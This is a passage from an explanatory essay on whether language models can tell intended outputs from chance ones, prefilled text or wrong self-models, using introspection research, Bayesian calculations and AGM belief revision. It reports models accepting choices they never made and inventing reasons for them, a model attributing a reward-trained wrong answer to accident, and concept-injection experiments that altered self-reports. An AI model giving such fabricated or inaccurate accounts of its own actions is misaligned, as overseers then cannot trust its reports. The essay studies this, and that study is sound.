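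The researchers conclude that the model keeps a record of what it intended to write about and compares its reply with that record. But the stored results also represent the question itself. After the first patch, the model may have compared its reply with an apparent request to describe haggis and judged the reply foreign because it didn't answer that request, without consulting any intention.

Two findings suggest that these verdicts don't come from the automatic reaction to surprise. First, the patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the reply was complete, just before the model's analysis. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs a verdict, not while it is writing the reply. Second, the researchers split the patch's effect on the model's internal state into a part along the directions that track surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The surprise and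 entropy part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder alone reproduced the full effect.

This evidence comes from one model and a few simple prompts, and the researchers could have missed a representation of surprise. But a separation would help explain some puzzling results about whether models recognise their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which models acting as judges preferred their own text because it was unsurprising to them, and other work in which surprise poorly predicted whether a small Llama model would say it had written a text. These findings can both be true if preference and explicit judgement use different processes.

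Models can do badly when someone asks them outright whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below 90% accuracy on this question, a level they could have reached by always answering "no". When they had to name which of ten models had written a text, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. Other results are more mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites one study in which models could partly distinguish their own text from other writing, and another in which they merely picked the answer they considered best.

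A model that notices a passage isn't its own may still continue in line with it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that recognising inserted text and departing from it are partly separate.

### Lindsey's test of unintended words

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Lindsey first published in October 2025, describes an experiment that bears more directly on intention. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

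A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said, or by checking what it had computed before the word appeared. To distinguish these, Lindsey used a technique called concept injection. For each word, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked about that word, then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a rough signature of the concept. Lindsey then added the signature for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the forced reply.

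The model more often said it had meant the word when the matching concept was injected. Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model disowned the reply with no injection, with the matching concept injected, and with an unrelated concept injected. The unrelated concept was there to check that injecting any concept wouldn't produce the same effect. Lindsey also tried injecting the matching concept only after the forced word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word. This did not have a similar effect, so a general inclination to talk about bread can't explain the result.

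Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the original sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't overwritten it. This check makes a mismatch between question and answer a less plausible explanation here than in the Llama patching experiment. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and many of the others showed a weaker effect. Lindsey concludes that the models partly rely on their earlier predictions when judging whether an output was theirs.

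The altered model's answer was false as an account of what happened, since Lindsey had chosen the word "bread". But the word did fit the model's state just before the reply, because with "bread" already active, the model would probably have been more likely to say it.

### When the model invents a reason

After accepting the forced word, the model also explained why the word had come to mind. In the two examples Lindsey describes, the model invented these explanations, since it hadn't chosen the word. One was plausible enough that the model asserted it confidently. In the other, the model suggested a connection between the sentence and the word "bread", recognised that the connection was bizarre and retracted it. A model can therefore be right that a word matches its earlier state and still invent an explanation for how the word got there.

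Llama's explanations raise a similar doubt. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone, but the instructions had suggested checking for changes of style and voice. In the patching tests, changing the stored question was enough to reverse the verdict, even with the reply's wording unchanged. Style may have played some part, but the explanation matches the instructions more closely than it matches the cause the researchers found.

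A model may also justify a choice it never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 models to pick the better of two chatbot responses and explain why. Wu then congratulated each model on choosing the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred A, it agreed and praised A for being "focused, clear, and relevant".

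The original choice was still in the conversation, so the models only had to read it. When Wu removed the reasons from the first reply and left just the chosen letter, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models remained almost perfect. Still, an AI that writes down its forecast with a reason before acting is more likely to catch a mismatch later than one that has to reconstruct its intention. The forecast can affect the behaviour, as the previous section explained, but the comparison no longer depends on the model's access to its own past states.

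People make this mistake too. In Wu's human version of the test, 50 participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed 13% at the time and gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. With the transcript in front of them, most of the models did far better than the people, and people and models may fail for different reasons.

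Sometimes a model has no earlier choice to remember. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Asked later for the number, it might answer "7". Suppose we run the game many times, using a temperature of 0 until that last question and a higher temperature for the answer. The model is in the same state in every run before it answers, yet the answers can differ, so it can't have chosen 7 beforehand in one run and 4 in another. It could have had a strong tendency towards 7, much as Llama tended towards certain foods, without making a separate decision in each run.

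If A had a 98% probability and B had 2%, and the model produced B by chance, it can still write a fluent argument for B afterwards. That argument wasn't the reason for B, because B came from a random draw and not from a preference for it.

### How far to trust "I did not mean that"

A model can also call a habit an accident. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, gives an example. During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24. It repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48, complaining, "I keep writing 48 by accident." The problem's answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Researchers traced the output through the model's internal activity and found a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model read the problem.

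Judging by the model's reasoning alone, 48 looked like a slip. But the model had a learned tendency to produce 48, so a self-model that treated each instance as a random error would have kept predicting 24. The complaint correctly identified a conflict between the calculation and the answer but gave the wrong cause.

Other research also suggests that models can detect something unusual without knowing what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used large open models to repeat Lindsey's related test of whether models notice an injected concept. The models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably name the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. In these trials, four open models often reported that someone had tampered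 with their internal states, even though they had been instructed to distinguish tampering from the effect of a prompt. This suggests that the models detect unusual states in general rather than interference specifically.

A model can also easily miss such a signal. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best settings and after an explanation of what to look for. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. Occasionally it noticed only after it had written the word. In one reply it denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then broke off with "wait, that's odd". It could have noticed that oddity by reading its own text, as any other reader could.

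Models also can't reliably tell how random their sampling was. As the previous section noted, they tend to judge their sampling temperature by how strange a sentence looks. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), three of four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant. A model that judges B the same way may blame chance whenever B looks out of character, but B would also look out of character if the self-model were wrong.

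"I did not mean that" is therefore a reason to investigate an output, but it doesn't establish what happened. A developer can check the claim against a forecast written before the choice, or against the probability the system gave B, if the software recorded that. If B had a 60% chance, the model's denial is wrong, even if B looks odd to it afterwards. If B had a 2% chance, the denial is right in the limited sense that the model strongly favoured A. If the two options were at 52% and 48%, the model barely favoured either, and there is no useful answer to which one it meant.

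## Telling a chance output from a wrong self-model

A model that has noticed an unexpected B still has to find out why B appeared. One output provides measurable evidence, but rarely enough to identify the cause, and a few reruns usually provide much more.

### Four causes and their signs

The simplest explanation is that the model's self-model was accurate and the 2% option came up by chance. If so, only about two in a hundred fresh runs of the same prompt, at the same settings, will end in B. If the software recorded token probabilities, they will also include a low probability at the point where the reply turned towards B, which may be long before the answer itself.

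The model may instead have misread the situation. Suppose it predicts that it will ask before deleting a folder, then deletes the folder without asking because the user had already given permission in a line the model overlooked when predicting. It was right that it asks unless it has permission, but wrong about whether it had permission. Rerunning the prompt can't distinguish this misreading from a mistaken self-model, because the model would keep deleting the folder without asking in either case. A better test is to point out the overlooked line and request a second prediction. If the model now predicts that it will delete the folder without asking, its self-model was correct. Removing the line from the prompt should also make the model ask first.

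When a model is wrong about its own tendencies, it predicts A despite understanding the situation, then does B repeatedly, both in fresh runs and on similar prompts. For example, GPT-5.5 could see the misleading note in the arithmetic problem about Alex's weight when it wrongly predicted that it would ignore the note.

Finally, B may be text the model did not write. A developer can prefill part of a reply, and an application can hand a conversation from one model to another. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that any language model can receive another's conversation history and carry on as if it had taken part. A log of who wrote what shows whether this happened. Without a log, the best sign is several unlikely tokens. One token with a 2% chance is ordinary, so this method can't detect a single inserted token. But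 five in a row, each with a 2% chance given the words before it, have a combined probability of about one in 300 million.

These causes can overlap. If the true rate of B is 10%, the self-model was wrong and B was also an unlikely draw. Server faults and unannounced model updates can also look like a mistaken self-model, because B may recur for as long as they last.

### How much evidence one B provides

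Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, based on its earlier probability and on how strongly it predicted that evidence. Suppose that B has a 2% chance if the self-model is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong, and that the model starts with a 5% probability of being wrong. Now imagine 1,000 models in this position. In 50 of them the self-model is wrong, and 20 of those output B. In the other 950 it is right, and 19 of those output B. So 20 of the 39 models that output B have a wrong self-model:

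$$P(\text{wrong}\mid B)=\frac{0.05\times 0.40}{0.05\times 0.40+0.95\times 0.02}\approx 0.51$$

This one output raises the probability that the self-model is wrong from 5% to 51%, because B is twenty times as likely if the self-model is wrong as if it is right. The self-model still has almost even odds of being right, so the model should neither keep its old forecast nor adopt a new description of itself. For the next run, it should give A a probability of about 79%. This is the average of 98%, the chance of A if the self-model is right, and 60%, the chance if it is wrong, weighted by how likely each case now is.

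Fresh runs can resolve the doubt quickly. A run that ends in A favours the original self-model only slightly, since A has a 98% chance if that self-model is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. It takes about six As to cancel one B. Ten fresh runs that all end in A lower the probability that the original self-model is wrong from 51% to about 0.8%, while four Bs in ten runs raise it to 99.99%.

These results depend on the starting figures. A 5% prior that the self-model is wrong is low for a model that made up its forecast on the spot, because models did poorly in the studies of self-prediction. With a prior of 30%, one B raises the probability that the self-model is wrong to about 90%. Small errors in a self-model also take far more runs to detect than large ones. If a wrong self-model means that B's real rate is 5% rather than 40%, one B raises the original 5% prior only to 12%, and ten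 runs without B then lower it only to 9%.

Instead of choosing between two fixed rates, a model can estimate the rate directly. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which represents a belief about a rate as if it came from a number of earlier runs, called pseudo-observations. If the estimate has mean $m$ and the weight of $n$ pseudo-observations, then after $k$ Bs in $N$ real runs it becomes

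$$\frac{nm+k}{n+N}$$

A 2% estimate with a weight of 50 pseudo-observations is equivalent to having seen one B and 49 As. One more B raises it to 2 in 51, or about 4%. With a weight of only 5, the same estimate corresponds to 0.1 Bs and 4.9 As, and one B raises it to 1.1 in 6, or about 18%. With a weight of 500, one B would raise it only to 2.2%. An estimate should therefore get a large weight if it summarizes recorded runs and a small weight if it is a guess.

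If ten fresh runs then produce four Bs, the estimate with a weight of 50 rises to about 10% and the one with a weight of 5 to about 32%. The 10% looks too low when five of the eleven real outputs were B. It is that low because the 50 pseudo-observations are counted as equal to real runs of this prompt. They should get less weight if they are based on an older version of the model or a different kind of task, and a burst of Bs is a reason to check whether they are.

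### Counting only the surprises

All these calculations assume that the model counts the As as well as the Bs. In practice, a model has reason to examine an output only when it contradicts the forecast, so it may count only the Bs and conclude that an accurate self-model is badly wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 choices with a true B rate of 2%, and so outputs B about 20 times. Its starting estimate is also 2%, with a weight of 50 choices, which is equivalent to 1 B in 50. If it adds only the 20 Bs it noticed, it gets 21 in 70, or 30%. If it adds all 1,000 choices, it gets 21 in 1,050, or 2%.

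Logging every forecast and outcome solves this problem. A model without a log should estimate how likely it was to notice something surprising even if its self-model is right. Suppose it knows only that at least one of fifty choices was B. The chance of that is 64% if the self-model is right and practically 100% if it is wrong, so the probability that the self-model is wrong rises only from 5% to about 8%. The same kind of selection occurs when a user saves one odd reply out of hundreds and shows it to the model.

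Selective noticing can also hide a real problem. The experiments on choice blindness showed that a model can accept an answer it didn't choose and invent reasons for it. If a model catches only a quarter of its Bs and counts the rest as As, a true rate of 40% looks like 10%.

A safe rule is to use the surprising output to decide what to test, then judge the self-model only on fresh runs. The table shows when this matters, using the same 5% prior and rates of 2% and 40%.

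| Bs in ten fresh runs | Probability the self-model is wrong, counting the first B | Probability from the fresh runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89% | 29% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 93% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

If the reruns produce zero or four Bs, the conclusion is the same whether or not the first B was a fair sample. If they produce two, the conclusion depends on whether it was, and the best response is to run the prompt more times.

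### When the model can't rerun itself

A chatbot usually can't rerun its own prompt mid-conversation, but an agent that can execute code sometimes can, by calling the same model through its provider's API. The new runs must start from the prompt before B, so that B can't affect them. Comșa and Shanahan describe a similar idea, in which a model generates several answers to a question and uses their similarity to report how certain it is.

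Without such tools, the model can look for earlier choices of the same kind in the conversation and count all of them. These are weaker evidence than fresh runs, because each answer was in the context when the model gave the next one. If there are none, the model can only report that it doesn't know whether B was chance or its rate of B is higher than it thought, because one case isn't enough to tell.

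A chance output is harder to tell from a wrong self-model when the temperature is unknown. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, B has a 2% chance if the self-model is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. At 0.5, those chances are 0.04% and 31%, so observing B once raises the probability that the self-model is wrong from 5% to about 97%. At 1.5, they are 7% and 43%, and the same observation raises it only to about 25%. A model that considers all three temperatures equally likely should average the chances of B before applying Bayes' rule. The averages are 3% if the self-model is right and 38% if it is wrong, which raises the probability that it is wrong to about 40%.

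At a temperature of 0, if one token settles the choice, the AI would not output B under either self-model, because A is the more likely option under both. An output of B would then suggest that the AI misread the situation, that text was inserted, or that the AI's tendency towards B is much stronger than under either self-model.

### Inferring the temperature from the text

A model that doesn't know its temperature might try to work it out from what it has written. Comșa and Shanahan tried this with Google's Gemini models in late 2024. When they asked Gemini for its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and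 answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH".

Comșa and Shanahan call this introspection under a deliberately undemanding definition, which requires only that a self-report accurately describe an internal state that helped cause the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the verdict. The definition still excludes some reports. When they asked Gemini how it had written a poem, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They concluded that it was probably imitating how people describe their own writing.

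*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that this definition is too loose. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but this isn't introspection. The paper proposes a stricter definition, under which the process must give information about the system's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

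The researchers also tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models did no better than chance at judging whether a sentence was written at a low temperature (0.5 or below) or a high one (1.5 or above), and they had no advantage in judging their own sentences. This doesn't directly contradict Comșa and Shanahan, who gave examples but made no claim about how often such judgements are accurate.

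Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises a different objection. People can misjudge what they feel, but a person who feels hungry can't wonder whose hunger it is. When a model judges temperature from text, whose temperature it is can be in doubt, because the text could have come from another system. Zakharova phrases the doubt as "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" This is also a practical problem for a model whose context may contain inserted text.

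When the aim is to explain B, accuracy matters more than whether the method counts as introspection. The person with the thermometer does learn that they have a fever, and a model that could reliably infer its sampling temperature from text could use the result too. But as the previous section noted, a model's judgements of its temperature mostly follow the style of the text. If a model infers a high temperature from an out-of-character B and then uses that temperature to excuse B, it counts the same evidence twice, so any estimate should come from other text.

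In principle, a model could judge its temperature better from its token probabilities than from style. At a temperature of 1, the average surprise of its tokens should match their entropy, and at higher temperatures it should be greater. In the choice between A and B, the average surprise rises from 0.14 bits at a temperature of 1 to 0.42 bits at 1.5. An outsider with only the text could not make this comparison. Llama's internal states contain a trace of surprise, as the previous section described, but the four models did no better than chance at judging their temperature, so there is no sign that they used anything similar. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

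### What an agent can learn from its own action

A model can also go wrong by treating its own output as information about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert is told where the prize is and so always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

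Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no access to $\theta$, so it imitates the expert's overall record and picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one.

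The correct calculation uses the do-operator, which marks a variable that someone has set, as opposed to one that someone has merely observed. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. If you see that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, you learn something about the time of year. If you turn it on for ten minutes yourself, you learn nothing about the time of year, because the season had no part in the decision. In the same way, the location of the prize determined the expert's choice but had no effect on the model's:

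$$P(\theta\mid do(a))=P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) requires in general that, for an action to be treated this way, the agent's own control signal set the variable independently of the variable's usual causes. A random draw between two boxes meets this condition. If the model already knew where the prize was, the two formulas would agree because there would be nothing left to infer. Once the box is open, the model can learn from its contents. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn about its task only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

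Their second example shows how the error can grow over time. A player repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds in favour of arm 3. In one simulated run, a model making this mistake pulled arm 3, which was not the best, in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it had mostly settled on the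 best arm by the end.

A chatbot could make the same mistake with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text often knew things the text didn't reveal, so the model has learned to treat a stated name as evidence. It then treats its own guess as evidence too and builds on it. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a predictor on its own outputs removes this mistake. Chatbots are trained a good deal on their own outputs, so the problem may be smaller in them than in a model trained only to predict text. A later section covers how far models drift when they condition on their own answers.

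The argument about the boxes concerns only $\theta$, the state of the world. Ortega and colleagues don't apply it to an agent that is unsure of its own tendencies, but extending it to that case gives a different answer. Suppose the model predicts that it will open box 1 98% of the time, with the same 5% doubt as before that its real rate for box 2 is 40%. It opens box 2. The prize is no more likely to be in box 2 than it was, but the probability that the self-model is wrong rises from 5% to 51%. If $\tau$ stands for the model's tendencies, then

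$$P(\theta\mid do(a))=P(\theta),\qquad P(\tau\mid a)\propto P(a\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)$$

The two results differ because $\theta$ had no influence on which box the model opened, while $\tau$ set the probabilities from which the system drew the choice. If a developer had typed "box 2" into the model's turn, $\tau$ would have had no influence either, and the text would be no evidence of the model's tendencies. It might still be evidence of where the prize was, if the developer knew.

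An idealised agent described by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, separates the two kinds of evidence in this way. The agent, Self-AIXI, updates its beliefs about its environment only from what it perceives, and its beliefs about its own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, only from what it does. After each action $a$, the weight of each candidate policy $\pi$ changes from $\omega$ to

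$$\omega'(\pi)=\omega(\pi)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability the candidate policy gave to the action, and $\zeta(a\mid h)$ is the weighted average of that probability over all the candidates. In the running example, the average probability of B is 0.039, so the weight of the wrong self-model becomes 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.039, or 51% again. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that the proof of Self-AIXI's eventual optimality relies on unjustified assumptions, but the update is Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on that proof.

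An agent can't fully separate what it learns about itself from what it learns about the world when something in the world resembles it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with a single set of beliefs about both themselves and their surroundings, so an action can change their beliefs about either. For example, if several copies of a model are working on similar tasks, one copy's output is evidence about what the others will do.

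A model's tendencies can also reflect what it knows about the world. If a model names Maxwell in nine of ten fresh runs, its training data may well have linked Maxwell to the paper, which is some evidence that Maxwell wrote it. A single "Maxwell" is much weaker evidence because it shows little about how often the model would give that name. Rereading the name later in the same conversation adds no evidence.

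## Revising the self-model by the AGM rules

A failed forecast can show that a self-model contains a mistake without showing where it is. Most forecasts follow from several beliefs together, so a failure proves only that those beliefs can't all be true. Suppose a model holds four beliefs about itself and its current task:

- I follow format instructions ($f$).
- This prompt has a format instruction, which asks for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data ($i$).
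- If I follow format instructions and this prompt has one, I output JSON ($f \wedge i \rightarrow j$).
- I answer in the user's language ($u$).

The model predicts that it will output JSON ($j$), then writes an ordinary paragraph. The model has to give up at least one of the first three beliefs, and it has no reason to give up the fourth.

The best-known theory of such changes is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing a rule has no effect if other rules still imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes AGM and later work based on it as still the core of the field.

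### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents beliefs as sentences. If $A$ is a set of sentences, $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is the set of everything that follows logically from them. A belief set is a set $K$ that contains all its own consequences, so $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$. The belief set built from the four sentences above therefore also contains $j$, "$j$ or $u$", and infinitely many other sentences. No real system works all of these out. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading a belief set as everything a believer is committed to, including sentences the believer has never thought of.

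A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion, written $K+p$, adds the sentence $p$ and whatever now follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$, along with enough other beliefs that $p$ no longer follows from the rest. Revision, $K \ast p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

If the model simply expanded its beliefs with "I did not output JSON" ($\neg j$), it would believe both $j$ and $\neg j$. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the model would be committed to believing everything. The Levi identity avoids this by building revision out of the other two operations:

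$$K \ast p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

In the example, the model first gives up the belief that it output JSON, along with any beliefs that support it, and then adds the belief that it did not.

AGM requires every revision to satisfy the conditions below. The first six are the basic postulates, and the last two are supplementary.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \ast p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \ast p)$ | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
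| Success | $p \in K \ast p$ | The believer accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | $K \ast p \subseteq K + p$ | The believer adds nothing except $p$ and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K \ast p = K + p$ | If $p$ doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the believer adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K \ast p$ | The result contains no contradiction unless $p$ is one. |
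| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, $K \ast p = K \ast q$ | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | $K \ast (p \wedge q) \subseteq (K \ast p) + q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together adds nothing beyond revising by $p$ and then adding $q$. |
| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K \ast p$, then $(K \ast p) + q \subseteq K \ast (p \wedge q)$ | If $q$ fits with the result of revising by $p$, learning both together gives everything that the two steps give. |

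The AGM postulates are standards for a rational believer, not descriptions of real ones. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) notes that, on this view, a real revision that breaks a postulate is irrational. The postulates also leave much open. They require the model to stop believing that it output JSON, but they don't require it to blame any particular belief for the mistake.

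### Three explanations for one failure

To find the candidates, AGM looks for the largest sets of old beliefs from which $j$ no longer follows. It calls these sets remainders. A remainder is as large as possible, in that putting back any missing belief would make $j$ follow again. The four sentences have three remainders:

| Beliefs that remain | Belief that goes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
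| $i$, $f \wedge i \rightarrow j$, $u$ | I follow format instructions | The model was mistaken about its own tendencies. |
| $f$, $f \wedge i \rightarrow j$, $u$ | This prompt has a format instruction | The model misread the prompt. |
| $f$, $i$, $u$ | If both, I output JSON | The tendency is real but has exceptions, such as an unlikely draw or text that someone else inserted. |

The belief about the user's language is in all three, because it is not needed to derive $j$. The first three beliefs are the only minimal set that implies $j$, so removing any one of them is enough to stop the rest from implying it.

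The last row combines two of the four causes in the previous section, chance and inserted text. The model can attribute the failed prediction to one of them alone only if it has a separate belief about each. If it also believed "I wrote this whole reply" and "no unlikely word changed its course", and its conditional belief also required both, there would be five remainders, including one for inserted text and one for an unlikely draw in sampling.

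A selection function, $\gamma$, chooses the remainders most worth keeping, and the believer retains only what they have in common:

$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp p)$$

$K \perp p$ is the set of all remainders, and the large symbol stands for intersection. This is partial meet contraction, the main innovation of the 1985 paper. If the model selects only the remainder without $i$, it concludes that it misread the prompt. If it can't decide between a misreading and a mistaken tendency, it selects both of those remainders and keeps only the conditional and $u$. Once it adds $\neg j$, it can infer that $f$ and $i$ aren't both true, but it takes no position on which is false. If it selects all three remainders, it keeps only $u$. Suspending judgement suits a model that has seen one failure and can't yet rerun the prompt.

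Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the contractions produced this way are exactly those that satisfy six basic postulates for contraction. Applying the Levi identity to these contractions produces exactly the revisions that satisfy the six basic postulates in the table. The two supplementary postulates also hold if the selection always picks the best remainders according to a consistent ranking.

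### Deciding which belief to protect

Gärdenfors proposed that such choices should depend on entrenchment, which measures how reluctant a believer is to give up one belief compared with another. Writing $p < q$ for "$q$ is more entrenched than $p$", and leaving aside logical truths, contraction by $p$ keeps an existing belief $q$ exactly when

$$p < (p \vee q)$$

The sentence "$p$ or $q$" means "if $p$ is false, $q$ is true". The model therefore keeps $u$ after giving up $j$ if "either I output JSON or I answer in the user's language" is more entrenched than "I output JSON". If $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ must be at least as entrenched as $p$, because the model cannot consistently give up $q$ and keep $p$.

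Gärdenfors wanted believers to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first, so a law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. This is risky for a self-model. "I follow format instructions" is general and explains many outputs, while "this prompt has a format instruction" concerns one case. Under this rule, a model would keep the general belief and give up the particular one, even though it can check the particular one by rereading the prompt. A model that consistently did this could explain away any number of failures, and models already tend to underestimate how often they behave harmfully.

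Entrenchment is better based on the evidence behind each belief, so that a belief drawn from many recorded runs outranks a guess. AGM doesn't supply this ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. They also note that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so a practical system with many beliefs has to approximate it.

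### Belief bases and closed sets

The three remainders came from a list of four sentences, which AGM theorists call a belief base. A base contains only the beliefs that someone holds in their own right, not everything that follows from them. The original theory instead applies the same procedure to the closed set $K$. If the language has only the four basic sentences $f$, $i$, $j$ and $u$, the closed set has eight remainders. There is one for each combination of true and false among $f$, $i$ and $u$ when $j$ is false, and half of them lack $u$.

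The eight postulates therefore don't guarantee that the unrelated belief survives. They even permit a revision that discards all the old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. If an AI revised this way after failing once to output JSON, its self-model would contain only the fact that it had failed. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) reports that the philosopher Hans Rott calls this kind of revision "amnesic".

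Logicians have proposed extra conditions that confine a revision to the parts of a belief set that share subject matter with the new information. These conditions would protect $u$, but the closed set contains $f$, $i$, $j$ and $u$ as separate beliefs, and nothing in it marks $j$ as a conclusion drawn from the others. Dividing the set as finely as possible puts each of the four in its own part, so learning $\neg j$ would change only the part about $j$. The model would always keep $f$ and $i$ and give up the conditional. A base avoids this because it records which beliefs the forecast came from.

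The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example of what a closed set leaves out. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their closed sets are identical, but when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. Similarly, a model that has measured its obedience to format instructions and to length limits separately should keep its belief about length limits when its belief about format proves wrong. If it inferred one belief from the other, it should reconsider both.

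The difference also matters in the long dispute over recovery, one of the six postulates for contraction:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

If a believer gives up $p$ and later accepts it again, recovery requires all the original beliefs to return. This seems right for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in their pocket. It seems wrong for someone who has read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later reports that she did have a child, recovery requires this person to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

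A self-model can run into the same problem. Suppose a test report leads a model to believe that it can write valid code in the data formats JSON and XML. It then learns that the report was about a different model, and gives up even the belief that it can write at least one of them. A new test shows that it can write at least one, but not which. Under recovery, the model again believes that it can write both, because the closed set contained "if I can write at least one, I can write JSON" as a consequence of "I can write JSON", and the contraction didn't remove that conditional. With a base, the model drops the two original beliefs and regains only the belief that it can write at least one.

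Replacing recovery in closed sets has proved difficult. One alternative, severe withdrawal, has the strange result that for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. If a scholar could give up the belief that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she could not give up the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. But the dispute matters less for revision than for contraction. After revising by $\neg j$, every conditional of the form "if $j$, then ..." is trivially true, so the conditionals that recovery preserves have no effect until there is reason to believe $j$ again.

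### Forecasts that no single output contradicts

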